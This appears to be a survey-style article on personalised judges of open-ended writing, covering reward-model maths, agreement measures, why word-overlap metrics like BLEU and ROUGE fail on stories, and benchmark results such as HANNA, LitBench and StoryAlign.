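# Personalised judges of open-ended text: training them on individual and group preferences and testing them against human ratings

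## What a personalised judge is asked to predict

A personalised judge is a model that predicts how a particular person or group would rate a piece of text. Researchers build such judges mainly for stories, plots and other open-ended writing, where readers often disagree about what is good. A developer can use one to compare text generators from one reader's point of view, or to choose the draft that reader would probably like best from several generated ones.

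Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Personalized Alignment for Evaluating Open-ended Text Generation*, open with two readers, Alice and Bob, and two plots that a language model wrote from the same premise. Alice prefers Plot A because it ends on an uplifting note. Bob prefers Plot B, which is more complex and has an ending he finds empathetic. Neither is mistaken, and a program that names one better plot for everybody will be wrong about which plot one of them prefers.

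### The task

Open-ended generation means producing text for which many different outputs can be equally good. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) defines a similar category, creative tasks. Following the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi, it calls a task creative when the product's worth is decided by people in the field, such as editors and juries, rather than by criteria fixed in advance, such as whether a program compiles. By this definition even mathematics and coding are creative, because people decide which code to merge and which results deserve prizes. A judge of such work can therefore be checked only against people's choices or ratings.

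A judge, in general, is a model that scores a text or picks the better of two. For judges built from large language models there is a compact notation, which comes from You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*:

ŷ = J(x, C)

Here x is the text being evaluated, ŷ is the verdict, and C is everything else the developer supplies, such as a rubric (a written list of criteria), a text to compare against, or worked examples.

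The judge becomes personalised when C contains information about a reviewer, the person whose ratings or choices the judge tries to predict. Wang and colleagues write this reviewer profile as p_u for reviewer u and build it from K past reviews, each consisting of a text, the reviewer's comment on it and the reviewer's rating. Given a new text x and the profile p_u, the judge must predict the rating y_u that this reviewer would give and, optionally, the reason e_u that the reviewer would offer. The same notation covers a group if u stands for the group and the profile describes its members or collects their ratings.

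Two profiles from their film-review data show what information a judge receives. The first reviewer gave scores of 1 and 5 out of 10 in two past reviews, one of which begins "Irredeemable!". The second reviewer gave a 10 to a thriller for its creepiness and a 7 to a collection of short horror stories. Both then reviewed a film about a financier whose affair ends in a courtroom. The first gave it a 2 and the second gave it a 6. Some of the difference is plainly severity, and a judge could predict much of it by noticing that one reviewer scores low and the other high. Taste is harder to infer from two reviews, although a careful judge might have guessed from the second reviewer's liking for the creepy and odd that a courtroom drama would score below that person's average.

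A consensus judge receives no profile and computes its verdict from x alone, so the verdict is the same for every reader. Wang and colleagues produce this condition by setting K to zero, and they call the result a "one-score-fits-all" evaluation. The counterpart in *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) is a "Base Judge", a general language model that compares two answers without any data about the person whose verdict it should match.

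Disagreement among readers limits how accurate a consensus judge can be. If 70% of readers prefer Plot A to Plot B, the judge does best by choosing Plot A, which is right for 70% of them. If readers are evenly split, either choice is right for only half. Ratings on a scale have a similar limit. In the film-review data of Wang and colleagues, each film in the training portion has about 28 reviews, and the scores for one film have a standard deviation of 1.97 points on a ten-point scale. Even a judge that predicted every film's true average would typically miss an individual's score by about two points.

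A given standard deviation can come from settled but different tastes or from somewhat random scoring, so it does not show how much of that spread a personalised judge can recover. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, pooled five public datasets, with 1,471 stories and 101 readers, and started from the hypothesis that real differences between readers explain much of the conflict among studies of AI fiction. Wang and colleagues assume for simplicity that each reviewer's preferences stay the same over the period of the reviews. Both assumptions are reasonable, but people also contradict themselves, and this inconsistency limits how closely any judge can agree with their ratings (the noise ceiling).

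### Ratings and choices

Human data for judges comes in two forms: ratings, where a person scores one text on a scale such as 1 to 10, and choices, where a person picks the text they prefer from a pair.

A rating records how much a reader liked a text, so a 2 means the reader disliked it, whatever the alternatives were. But people use rating scales differently, as the two film reviewers did. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), which describes a public website where visitors compare the answers of two anonymous chatbots, collected choices instead because holding a large crowd to one grading standard seemed difficult. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) cites earlier support for choices from a 2000 questionnaire study, in which forced choices separated people's preferences more finely than ratings did and produced fewer extreme scores.

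A choice between two texts doesn't show how much the reader liked either one. Someone who picks Plot A over Plot B may love both or be unable to finish either, which is presumably why Chatbot Arena has a button for "both are bad" as well as one for a tie. Choices are enough for a developer who only needs to rank drafts, but one who wants to know whether a reader will enjoy a story at all needs ratings.

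Ratings are easy to convert into choices, but the conversion can't be reversed. Marco and colleagues show the usual method. They first rescale each reader's scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. Scores of 4, 7 and 9, for example, become 0, 0.6 and 1. They then turn each pair of texts with different scores into a choice for the higher-scoring text, and drop pairs with equal scores. Twenty ratings yield up to 190 choices, but these contain no more information than the original ratings.

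The treatment of ties changes what a judge has to predict. For their story data, Wang and colleagues used annotators' answers to five questions about pairs of plots, such as which plot was more interesting and which had the better ending. Annotators could also answer that both plots were good or that neither was, but the researchers removed these answers because they express no preference. A judge tested on the remaining answers never has to recognise indifference. By contrast, He and colleagues kept "neutral" as a third answer, so their judge must predict whether the person has a preference as well as which option they prefer. Random guessing gives an accuracy of one half on the first kind of test and one third on the second, so accuracies on the two are not comparable.

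### From choices to scores

A reward model is trained on human choices to give a higher number to the text people prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual design, in which a developer adds a small layer to a language model. The layer turns the model's internal representation of the text into a single number, r. The human data contains only choices, and the Bradley–Terry model relates them to r.

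The model assumes that each text has a positive strength, s, and that the chance of A beating B is A's share of their combined strength, s_A / (s_A + s_B). Writing each strength as e^r lets the scores take any value, positive or negative, and the formula becomes:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns the difference between two rewards into a probability. A difference of zero gives 0.5. The prediction depends only on this difference, so adding 10 to every reward changes no prediction, and a reward of 3.2 has no meaning by itself.

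Training looks for scores that make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. For one pair, that amounts to minimising this loss:

loss = −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Suppose the model gives Plot A a score of 1.5 and Plot B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that a reader prefers A is σ(1) = 0.73. The loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31 if the reader chose A and −ln 0.27 = 1.31 if the reader chose B. Choosing B also moves each score further, by 0.73 rather than 0.27 per unit of step size, so surprising choices change the scores more than expected ones.

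If Alice's and Bob's opposite choices go into the same training set, the total loss is smallest when the two plots have equal scores. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) gives the same example with a formal and a casual answer, where the shared model averages the two users' conflicting signals and satisfies neither of them. If seven readers in ten choose A, the best-fitting score difference is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. A score gap in a pooled reward model therefore reflects how lopsided the vote was, not how strongly any one reader feels.

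The personalised version gives each reviewer a separate scoring function, r_u:

P(u prefers A to B) = σ(r_u(A) − r_u(B))

Alice's function can now rank Plot A first while Bob's ranks it second. But Lee and colleagues note that users in PRISM, a public dataset of people's conversations with language models, average only 5.7 conversations each, which is far too few to train a separate model for every person. Methods for personalised judging are mostly different ways of learning from other people's data while still allowing each person's preferences to differ.

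*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four assumptions of the model and adds that real data often violates them. Giving each reviewer a function r_u removes only the assumption that it makes no difference who is choosing. The model still assumes that a single number captures a text's appeal, that only the difference between two numbers matters, and that preferences are transitive, so anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

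Those assumptions can fail for one person too. An annotator in Wang and colleagues' data judged Plot A more interesting and more surprising than Plot B, with better characters and a better ending, but thought Plot B would make the better book or film. A single score per plot cannot represent both judgements. A reader who picks whichever plot wins on most of several such qualities can even prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no single score per plot can reproduce that cycle. One remedy is to predict each quality separately, as Wang and colleagues do for their plot pairs.

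### Measuring agreement

To test a judge, a researcher compares its predictions with the reviewer's actual ratings or choices on texts that were not in the profile. Four measures recur in this literature. Here are four stories that one reader has rated, with a judge's predictions:

| Story | Reader's rating | Judge's prediction | Reader's rank | Judge's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
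| B | 7 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Kendall correlation, written τ, works on pairs. Four stories make six pairs. The judge orders A above B, A above C, A above D, B above D and C above D, all as the reader does. It goes wrong on B and C, which the reader rated 7 and 4 and the judge 5 and 6. Kendall correlation is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the number of pairs:

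τ = (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67

A value of 1 means the two orderings are identical, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and unrelated orderings score 0 on average.

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs on which the judge favours the text that the person favours, here 5/6 or 83%. Without ties, it equals (τ + 1)/2, so it carries the same information as Kendall correlation (τ). A τ of 0.3 can look weaker than the equivalent accuracy of 65%. Ratings on a ten-point scale produce many ties, and variants of τ treat ties differently, so two published values can be safely compared only if both use the same variant.

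Pearson correlation measures how closely the ratings themselves follow a straight line, and for these stories it is 0.82. Spearman correlation, which is 0.80 here, is Pearson correlation computed on the ranks of the ratings, so it depends only on their order.

Adding two points to every prediction in the table would leave all four measures unchanged, so they don't show whether a judge's predictions are consistently too high. Such an error doesn't matter when choosing between drafts, but it would mislead anyone who wants to know the rating itself.

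A judge's score also depends on whose ratings go into the calculation. The table covers one reader, so the judge can score well only by telling the stories apart. Researchers often pool ratings from many reviewers, which lets a judge score better by knowing which reviewers are severe. For example, the two film reviewers' past scores average 3 and 8.5. A judge that predicted those averages for the courtroom film would put the two reviewers in the right order without reading the plot.

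### The order of the work

The developer of a personalised judge first decides whose preferences it should predict, because that determines which ratings to collect and from whom. The developer then chooses a method: fine-tuning a model to use past reviews, as Wang and colleagues did, prompting a general model, learning a reward function with parameters for each person, or learning a written checklist for each person. Next, the developer tests the judge against people's own ratings and checks for shortcuts, such as rewarding polished prose regardless of the reader. All of this requires data about readers, which is expensive to collect. The older way of scoring generated text compares it with a human-written text, so it needs no data about readers.

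## Why word-overlap scores fail on stories

These older scores, called reference-based metrics, compare a text with a reference, which is a human-written text for the same prompt. The two best-known, BLEU (2002) and ROUGE (2004), count shared words and phrases. Researchers designed BLEU for translation and ROUGE for summaries, where competent writers working from the same source produce fairly similar texts. They later applied both to stories, which can be very different even when competent writers start from the same premise.

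### How BLEU and ROUGE work

Both metrics count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. "The old house" has three 1-grams, two 2-grams ("the old" and "old house") and one 3-gram.

BLEU measures precision, the share of the generated text's n-grams that also occur in the reference. For each n from 1 to 4, a program counts the n-grams in the generated text and works out what share of them, p_n, the reference contains. An n-gram earns credit no more often than it occurs in the reference, so writing "the" fifty times doesn't help. The program then takes the geometric mean of the four shares. A text of a few safe words could have perfect precision, so the last step multiplies the result by a brevity penalty, BP:

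BLEU = BP × (p_1 × p_2 × p_3 × p_4)^(1/4)

BP is 1 if the generated text is at least as long as the reference. Otherwise it is e^(1 − r/c), where r is the reference's length and c is the generated text's length. A text half as long as its reference loses 63% of its score.

Lin's *ROUGE* proposed a family of metrics based on recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that also occur in the generated text. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of consecutive words. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, possibly with other words in between, and divides its length by the length of the reference.

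Lin compares two candidates, "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police", with the reference "police killed the gunman". The candidates report opposite events but get the same ROUGE-2 score, because each shares only one 2-gram with the reference, "the gunman". Their ROUGE-L scores differ, with 0.75 for the first and 0.5 for the second.

### A scrambled story beats a good one

Take the premise "A lighthouse keeper finds a letter addressed to a drowned sailor" and this two-sentence reference story:

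> The keeper read the letter to the sea. Then he lit the lamp and waited for an answer.

A second writer does something else with the premise:

> She never opened it. Each winter she moved it to a drier shelf, in case he came asking.

The third text is the reference with its words out of order:

> Waited for an answer the lamp and then he lit the sea the keeper read to the letter.

Each text has 18 words, so the brevity penalty is 1. Ignoring capitals and punctuation, the scores against the reference are:

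| | New story | Scrambled copy |
|---|---|---|
| Shared 1-grams | 2 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| Shared 2-grams | 0 of 17 | 13 of 17 |
| Shared 3-grams | 0 of 16 | 6 of 16 |
| Shared 4-grams | 0 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| BLEU | 0 | 0.44 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0 | 0.76 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.11 | 0.28 |

The new story shares only "to" and "he" with the reference. Its BLEU score is zero because a geometric mean is zero if any of the shares is zero. Many implementations add a small constant to avoid this, but that would not change which text scores highest. ROUGE-L depends most on word order and comes closest to a sensible result, but the nonsense still scores two and a half times as high as the story.

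Many other scrambles would score as well. Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn point out in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* that one can cut a text wherever two neighbouring words are not neighbours in the reference, then shuffle the pieces without losing any matches. The scrambled copy above falls into five pieces, so 120 orders score at least 0.44. An 18-word machine translation in their paper falls into eight pieces, which can be arranged in 40,320 orders.

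Callison-Burch and colleagues also found BLEU failing in a real evaluation, a 2005 comparison of Arabic-to-English translation systems. The entry that people ranked first came sixth by BLEU. English speakers had helped to produce that entry by choosing among machine translations and editing the result, whereas the other entries in the analysis came from fully automatic systems of one type. BLEU explained 87% of the variation in human scores for how much of the meaning each system preserved when that entry was left out, but only 14% when it was included. BLEU worked for comparing similar systems but failed on a text that was good in a different way, and good stories from one premise differ from each other far more than those translations did.

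### Three separate faults

Word-overlap scores fail partly because a prompt can have many good answers, and the metric compares each story with only one of them. A story in which a drowned man's letter stays unopened scores low because the reference story has someone read it aloud. Adding references helps when the range of good answers is small, and Lin's software accepts several and uses the best match. But nobody can collect enough stories to cover everything a writer might do with the letter.

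These metrics also match words, while readers respond to plot and effect. If the keeper "smashed the lamp" instead of lighting it, only one word in 18 changes, but the story has a different ending. A faithful retelling in different words, however, scores badly. BLEU gave one translation in the 2005 evaluation no credit for "will not attend" where the reference had "would boycott", or for "interfering" where it had "meddling".

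The remaining fault is that both metrics are consensus judges. They give a story the same score for every reader, because their formulas include no information about the reader. Correcting the other faults would not change this, even if a metric assessed plot perfectly and had every good story as a reference.

Embedding scores partly fix the problem with word matching by counting words with similar meanings, such as "meddling" and "interfering", as near matches. BERTScore, the most common, uses a language model to turn each word into a vector that depends on the words around it. It pairs each word with the word in the other text whose vector is most similar, then averages the similarities. Averaging over the reference's words gives recall, averaging over the generated text's words gives precision, and the final score is usually their harmonic mean.

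BERTScore does not fix the other two faults. "She never opened it" is not a paraphrase of "The keeper read the letter", so better vectors should not make the two stories look alike. It also has no information about the reader. It only partly fixes word matching, because an average over pairs of words does not explicitly represent who did what, or why the ending works.

### HANNA

How much these faults matter depends on how well the scores agree with human ratings. Chhun, Colombo and colleagues (2022), in *Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics*, built a dataset called HANNA to measure this. They took 96 prompts from a Reddit forum for short fiction and collected eleven stories for each, one by a person and one from each of ten systems, for a total of 1,056 stories. Three raters scored every story from 1 to 5 on relevance to the prompt, coherence, empathy, surprise, engagement and complexity.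 They then compared the average ratings with 72 automatic metrics, using the human story as the reference where a metric needed one. They left the human stories out of the correlations because they scored far above the rest.

For the story-level correlation, they correlated a metric's scores with the ratings across the ten systems' stories for each prompt, then averaged the results over the 96 prompts. For the system-level correlation, they averaged each system's metric scores and ratings over all its stories, then correlated the ten pairs of averages. Most metrics had a Kendall correlation below 0.5 at the story level and between 0.4 and 0.7 at the system level.

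Even the best of the 72 metrics for each criterion show the gap. These are Pearson correlations, without their signs:

| Criterion | Best metric, story level | Best metric, system level |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.43 | 0.80 |
| Coherence | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| Empathy | 0.33 | 0.90 |
| Surprise | 0.33 | 0.93 |
| Engagement | 0.43 | 0.93 |
| Complexity | 0.59 | 0.96 |

These figures are somewhat inflated, because picking the best of 72 metrics on the same data favours those that scored well by chance. At the story level, the best metrics for coherence and surprise were simple counts of repeated and new word sequences, which use no reference text. BLEU was not among the top metrics.

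The correlations at the two levels differ mainly because averaging cancels errors. Suppose a metric's score for each story is the system's true quality plus random error, and the error's standard deviation is three times that of quality across systems. On single stories, the metric's correlation with quality is 1/√(1 + 9), or 0.32. Averaging over 96 stories divides the error's standard deviation by √96, or about 9.8, which raises the correlation to 0.96, even though the metric is no better at judging a single story. This simplified model assumes no error in the human ratings, but it produces a gap about as large as the one in HANNA.

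A metric can also get a high system-level correlation by separating a few obviously weak systems from the better ones. In HANNA, average ratings ranged from 1.86 for the worst system to 2.73 for the best. DepthScore, an embedding metric, had the highest system-level correlations for engagement and complexity, yet Chhun and colleagues found it very poorly suited to deciding which of two systems was better.

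Such a metric could be of some use to a developer who wants to know which generator is better on average. Choosing a draft for a particular reader means comparing individual stories, and the results were weak at that level. They were also for an average reader, and averaging can hide wide disagreement. For one prompt about an exterminator in the afterlife, the three raters gave the human-written story 1, 3 and 4 for complexity.

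### OpenMEVA

Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *OpenMEVA*, had obtained even lower correlations a year earlier. They collected 2,000 stories from five systems. Half were five-sentence everyday stories, and half were longer stories from the same Reddit forum. Five raters scored each story's overall quality. The Pearson correlations were:

| Metric | Five-sentence stories | Longer stories |
|---|---|---|
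| BLEU | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| BERTScore | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| UNION | 0.41 | 0.33 |

UNION, the best metric on both sets, needs no reference. Its developers trained a model to tell human-written stories from deliberately damaged ones. BERTScore did noticeably better in HANNA, where one version reached 0.43 for engagement. Part of the difference may arise because HANNA compares stories that share a prompt and a reference. Guan and colleagues pooled stories from all prompts, which adds error because some references are easier to match than others.

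Their ratings also contain less personal taste than most. Raters subtracted points for faults such as repetition, unrelated events and contradictions. The researchers rejected a rater's work on a set of stories if the rater gave the human story less than four points or a deliberately damaged story more than two. This removed 38.7% of the work on the short stories and 75.4% on the longer ones. This is a reasonable way to exclude careless raters, but it also excludes anyone who read the human story attentively and disliked it. Because the procedure removed much of the variation in taste, that variation can't explain BLEU's near-zero correlations.

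Guan and colleagues also tested metrics on altered human-written stories. They included only metrics that don't use a reference, because an unaltered human story would be its own reference and score perfectly. In one test, they damaged a single aspect of a story, such as by repeating a sentence or swapping a cause with its effect, and checked whether the metric scored the original higher. On the short stories, UNION's scores had a correlation of 0.55 with whether a story was free of repeated words, and 0.14 with whether its causes and effects were in the right order. Perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text, tended to favour stories with repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict.

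The other test changed stories in ways that should not affect their scores, such as substituting synonyms or adding a few typing errors. Typing errors in fewer than 2% of the words lowered UNION's scores so consistently that the correlation between score and correct spelling was 0.60. UNION was much more sensitive to spelling than to whether one event could have caused another. Removing the reference meant that good stories were no longer penalised for differing from it, but these metrics still responded mostly to the surface of the text.

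### Newer metrics and an off-the-shelf judge

Both benchmarks are dated, because their stories came from GPT-2 and its contemporaries and many had faults that current models rarely produce. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) repeated the comparison with newer text in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*. They took 100 human stories from the Reddit forum and had five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, write another 100. Then 115 people rated the stories on creativity and ten related qualities without knowing who had written them.

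The study's seven automatic metrics measure properties such as unusual phrasing, varied vocabulary and repeated sentence structure. None of them compares a story with a reference text, so the study doesn't retest BLEU, ROUGE or BERTScore. Most of the metrics' correlations with the human ratings were between −0.2 and 0.2. The Creativity Index, which measures how much of a text's wording does not already appear on the web, had a correlation of 0.07 with rated creativity. The strongest positive correlation was 0.29, between repetitive grammar and how elaborate people found a story.

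The researchers also asked a general language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to rate the stories using the same definitions. Human raters scored the AI-written and human-written stories similarly, giving the AI-written ones significantly higher scores only for authenticity and elaboration. The model scored the AI-written stories higher on all eleven qualities. For novelty, it gave them an average of 4.90 out of 5 and the human stories 4.20, while people gave them 3.18 and 3.03. It gave every AI-written story a perfect 5 on six qualities, including creativity and originality, so its scores on those qualities can't be used to choose among them. Its ratings of the human stories varied more but matched people's ratings only loosely (Kendall correlation of 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise).

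The evidence for a bias towards AI-written stories is stronger than the evidence about individual stories, because it rests on averages over 100 stories. Each story had only 2.2 human ratings on average, and that much noise would lower any judge's correlation with them. The bias is better described as a bias towards the way language models write than as self-preference, the term Tutone and colleagues use, because Llama wrote none of the stories. They tested only one judge, which is older and weaker than the models that wrote the stories, so the size of the bias may differ in current models. Language-model judges have other biases too, and a personalised judge built on such a model may inherit them. Replacing a word-overlap score with a general model therefore doesn't solve the problem by itself.

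### When a reference is useful

Reference texts work well for tasks with a narrow range of good answers. Lin found that, for 100-word summaries of single news documents in the 2002 data, most versions of ROUGE had a system-level correlation of about 0.99 with human scores. The human judges had scored each summary by how much of a reference summary's content it covered, which is nearly what ROUGE measures. For 100-word summaries of several documents at once, ROUGE-L's correlation was only 0.49 on the 2001 data with one reference. Lin suspected that the samples were too small. It may also have been lower because writers have more freedom over what to include when they summarise several documents.

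A reference can also be personal: if each user's reference is something they wrote, the same generated text gets different scores for different people. In *ExPerT*, Salemi, Killingback and Zamani (2025) developed a metric for this situation. They argue that only the person who asked for a text can judge it reliably, and that a judge without that person's own text may be guessing at their preferences.

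ExPerT uses a language model to compare the two texts topic by topic. The model first lists the topics in each text, together with the sentences that support them. For each topic, it then picks the best match in the other text, or none. For every matched pair it makes two yes-or-no decisions, one on whether the content agrees and one on whether the writing style does, and gives a reason for each. In the version that worked best, a pair scores the average of the two decisions, so 0, 0.5 or 1. Dividing the total by the number of topics in the user's text gives recall, R, and dividing it by the number in the generated text gives precision, P. The final score is their harmonic mean:

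F = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose a user's review of a novel covers four topics, a generated review covers five, and three of the topics match. One matching pair agrees in content and style, so it scores 1. The other two agree only in content, so they score 0.5 each. The total is 2, so R is 2/4 = 0.5, P is 2/5 = 0.4 and F is 0.44.

Salemi and colleagues tested ExPerT by showing annotators 100 pairs of generated reviews, research abstracts and topic-based posts. Each pair came with the user's own version, and annotators chose the text closer to it in content and style. ExPerT agreed with the majority on 74% of the pairs, against 69% for the two next-best metrics, which simply asked a language model for a score. The paper reports this as a 7.2% relative improvement. BERTScore agreed on 59%, while ROUGE-L (50%) and BLEU (47%) did no better than chance. The researchers kept only pairs on which at least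 one metric disagreed with the others, so these figures don't describe performance on ordinary pairs.

A gain of five pairs in a hundred is small, and it concerns resemblance. The annotators were not the users, and nobody asked the users which text they preferred. A second experiment gives better evidence that ExPerT responds to the individual. When the researchers replaced a growing share of user profiles with strangers' profiles before generating the texts, the average score fell steadily.

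For stories, the larger difficulty is that people's writing is a poor guide to what they like to read. Most thriller readers have never written a thriller, and those who have may admire books unlike their own. A text written by the user is also still only one reference. It works best as a reference when the task is to write as the user would, and researchers still use it for that. *MIRROR* (Lai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scored personalised headlines and abstracts against the users' own with ROUGE-1 and BERTScore, and added ExPerT and a general language-model judge to cover more than shared wording.

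Wang and colleagues also used word overlap to evaluate explanations. Their judge, PerSE, can write the reason a reviewer would give, and they used BLEU and ROUGE to compare this with what the reviewer actually wrote. The reference comes from the right person and concerns the right text, so a high score indicates that the explanation makes similar points in similar words, but not that it expresses the same opinion. If the reviewer wrote "the ending did not work for me" and the judge writes "the ending did work for me", ROUGE-1 is 0.86. Stock phrases found in most film reviews also raise the score, whoever the reviewer is. It would be useful to compare each explanation with other reviewers' comments on the same film as well, since a personalised explanation should overlap most with its own reviewer's comment.

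## Deciding whether to model everyone, a group or one person

A judge trained on readers' choices doesn't need reference texts. Pooled choices from thousands of strangers are far easier to get than a long record of one person's opinions, so it is worth knowing how well a consensus judge performs before collecting data on individual preferences.

### How far a consensus judge gets

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) introduces a training set of 43,827 story pairs from the Reddit forum that also supplied HANNA's prompts. Users post stories in reply to prompts and upvote the ones they like. In each pair, the story with more upvotes counts as better.

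Raw vote counts make poor labels because older stories have had more time to collect votes and longer stories tend to win. Fein and colleagues therefore kept a pair only if the winner appeared later than the loser. They also required at least ten upvotes per story and a clear gap in upvotes, and removed pairs until the shorter story won as often as the longer one. A small model trained on pairs that ignored posting time levelled off at 65% accuracy. Another, trained without the length correction, reached 70% and usually favoured the longer story. Both trained on many more pairs than the filtered set contains.

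The test set has 2,480 pairs of stories posted from 2023 onwards:

| Judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry reward model, trained on LitBench | 78% |
| Language model trained to name the better story | 78% |
| Language model trained to write its reasoning first | 72% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, untrained | 73% |
| GPT-4.1, untrained | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 58% |

The best reward model is also a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, so training on the forum's votes added about 20 points. This reward model beat the best untrained judge in the study by five points.

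Fein and colleagues then tested this reward model on new text. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model picked the best and the worst. Forty-six paid readers in the US and UK judged these pairs, with 10 to 13 readers per pair. The readers preferred the reward model's top pick only 56.4% of the time.

### Why new readers agreed so little

Part of the drop from 78% to 56.4% arises because the two figures measure different things. On LitBench, the judge has to pick the story that a crowd preferred overall, whereas the second figure measures agreement with individual readers. If readers split 65 to 35 on a typical pair, a judge that picks the crowd's favourite 78% of the time would agree with a randomly chosen reader on 0.78 × 0.65 + 0.22 × 0.35, or about 58%, of choices. Differing tastes alone could therefore explain most of the drop.

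The population changed too. Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs and found that winning stories often had a twist or a clever joke. A simple statistical model of the votes also linked winning to witty dialogue and self-referential storytelling, and losing to long stretches of world-building. People who don't use the forum may not share these tastes.

The stories also differed. Sixty-four answers from language models to one prompt are probably more alike than stories by different people, so readers have fewer clear differences in quality to agree on. Taking the highest and lowest of 64 scores also tends to select the stories that the reward model has misjudged most. Separate evidence that the model transfers poorly comes from five other writing benchmarks, most of them built around edited AI-written drafts. It scored between 47% and 54% on four of them and 67% on the fifth.

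The number of votes for each story in a pair would help to separate these explanations, because the average of 56.4% is consistent with both. If twelve readers typically split 7 to 5, the model picked the majority's favourite in almost nine pairs out of ten, and only a personalised judge could do much better. If they typically split 11 to 1, it picked the favourite in fewer than six pairs out of ten, and the remedy is a better consensus judge.

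### A larger training set

*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trained a reward model called StoryReward on about 100,000 story pairs, more than twice as many as LitBench has. Readers supplied few of the labels. In about 6,000 pairs, the preferred story is the one with more readers on a Chinese website. In about 30,000, the preferred story is human-written and the rejected one is a language model's rewrite of it with, for example, a different ending. In about 10,000, two language models continued the same story, and the preferred continuation came from the model that had seen the human author's continuation. In the rest, roughly half of the total, a language model picked the better of two generated stories.

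The StoryRMB benchmark has 1,133 items. In each, a judge must pick the best of four stories, so random guessing would score 25%. The version of StoryReward built on Qwen3-8B scored 75.0%, while the best existing judge, GPT-4o, scored 66.3%. The version built on Llama 3.1 scored only 61.4% with the same training pairs. Four language models first ranked the benchmark's stories. People then checked those rankings, or ranked the stories themselves where the models disagreed strongly. A high score therefore partly reflects agreement with preferences that language models share.

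A second experiment relied on human rankings alone, with annotators ranking 16 generated stories for each of about 100 premises. The researchers compared StoryReward's pick with each rival judge's, and StoryReward's was the worse of the two in fewer than 30% of cases. This is better evidence that StoryReward can choose among drafts for an average reader.

Existing judges did much worse on StoryRMB when the best story was human-written, which fits the bias towards AI-written stories that Tutone and colleagues found in Llama. StoryReward did better on these items, but its training pairs repeatedly ranked a human text above a language model's rewrite, so it may have learned to recognise human prose as well as to judge its quality.

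### Whether written reasoning helps

Fein and colleagues found that reasoning lowered accuracy from 78% to 72%. Their reasoning judge learned by imitating explanations written by GPT-4.1. Larger versions of it reached only 74%.

Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Creativity*, had more success with a generative reward model, a judge that writes an analysis of both stories before giving a verdict. They started with more than 4,000 pairs of stories in which professional screenwriters had chosen the better one. Gemini 2.5 Pro analysed each pair twice, once in each order, and the researchers kept an analysis only if both verdicts matched the screenwriter's. This left about 1,400 pairs, and they trained the judge to imitate the analyses of those pairs.

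The judge then went through reinforcement learning. For each pair, it wrote several analyses, and training made the ones that ended in the correct verdict more likely. This stage used the screenwriters' remaining pairs and further pairs on which several language models had agreed. On 500 test pairs labelled by screenwriters, the largest judge reached 68.3%, up from 63.1% after imitation alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 60.0%, and a Bradley–Terry reward model built on the same base model as the judge reached 54.1%.

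The gap between 68.3% and 54.1% is weaker evidence for reasoning than it looks. The trained reward model did worse than Gemini did without training for the task, probably because its training data was unsuitable. Li and colleagues drew much of that data from language models' verdicts. They also don't report results for a judge that names the better story without writing an analysis, the kind that did best in LitBench. The improvement from 63.1% to 68.3% is better evidence because the judge wrote analyses at both stages. It suggests that reasoning works better when training rewards the verdict it leads to than when the judge only copies another model's explanations, which is the only kind of reasoning training LitBench tested. However, the second stage also added data, which may account for some of the improvement.

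*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes a stronger case for reward models that reason before scoring than its results support. Its benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,800 pairs of AI-written texts in English and Chinese. It excludes faulty texts and pairs with large differences in length, so that the two texts in a pair should differ only in creativity, style and emotional effect. Four reward models that output only a score averaged 52.7% accuracy, close to guessing. The paper contrasts this with 81.8% for reward models that reason first, but that figure is one model's score on the English pairs. The other two reasoning models scored between 50% and 63%. The models differed in training as well as in whether they reasoned, and one of the four that output only a score was built for mathematics.

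Ying and colleagues found practically no correlation between reasoning ability and accuracy among 14 untrained judges, whose accuracy averaged 53.9%. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracies between 51% and 64% for newer general models on a sample of the same pairs. Turning on Qwen3-32B's thinking mode raised its accuracy from 62% to 64%. GPT-5.2 scored 53% and reversed its preference on 46% of the pairs when the researchers swapped the order of the texts.

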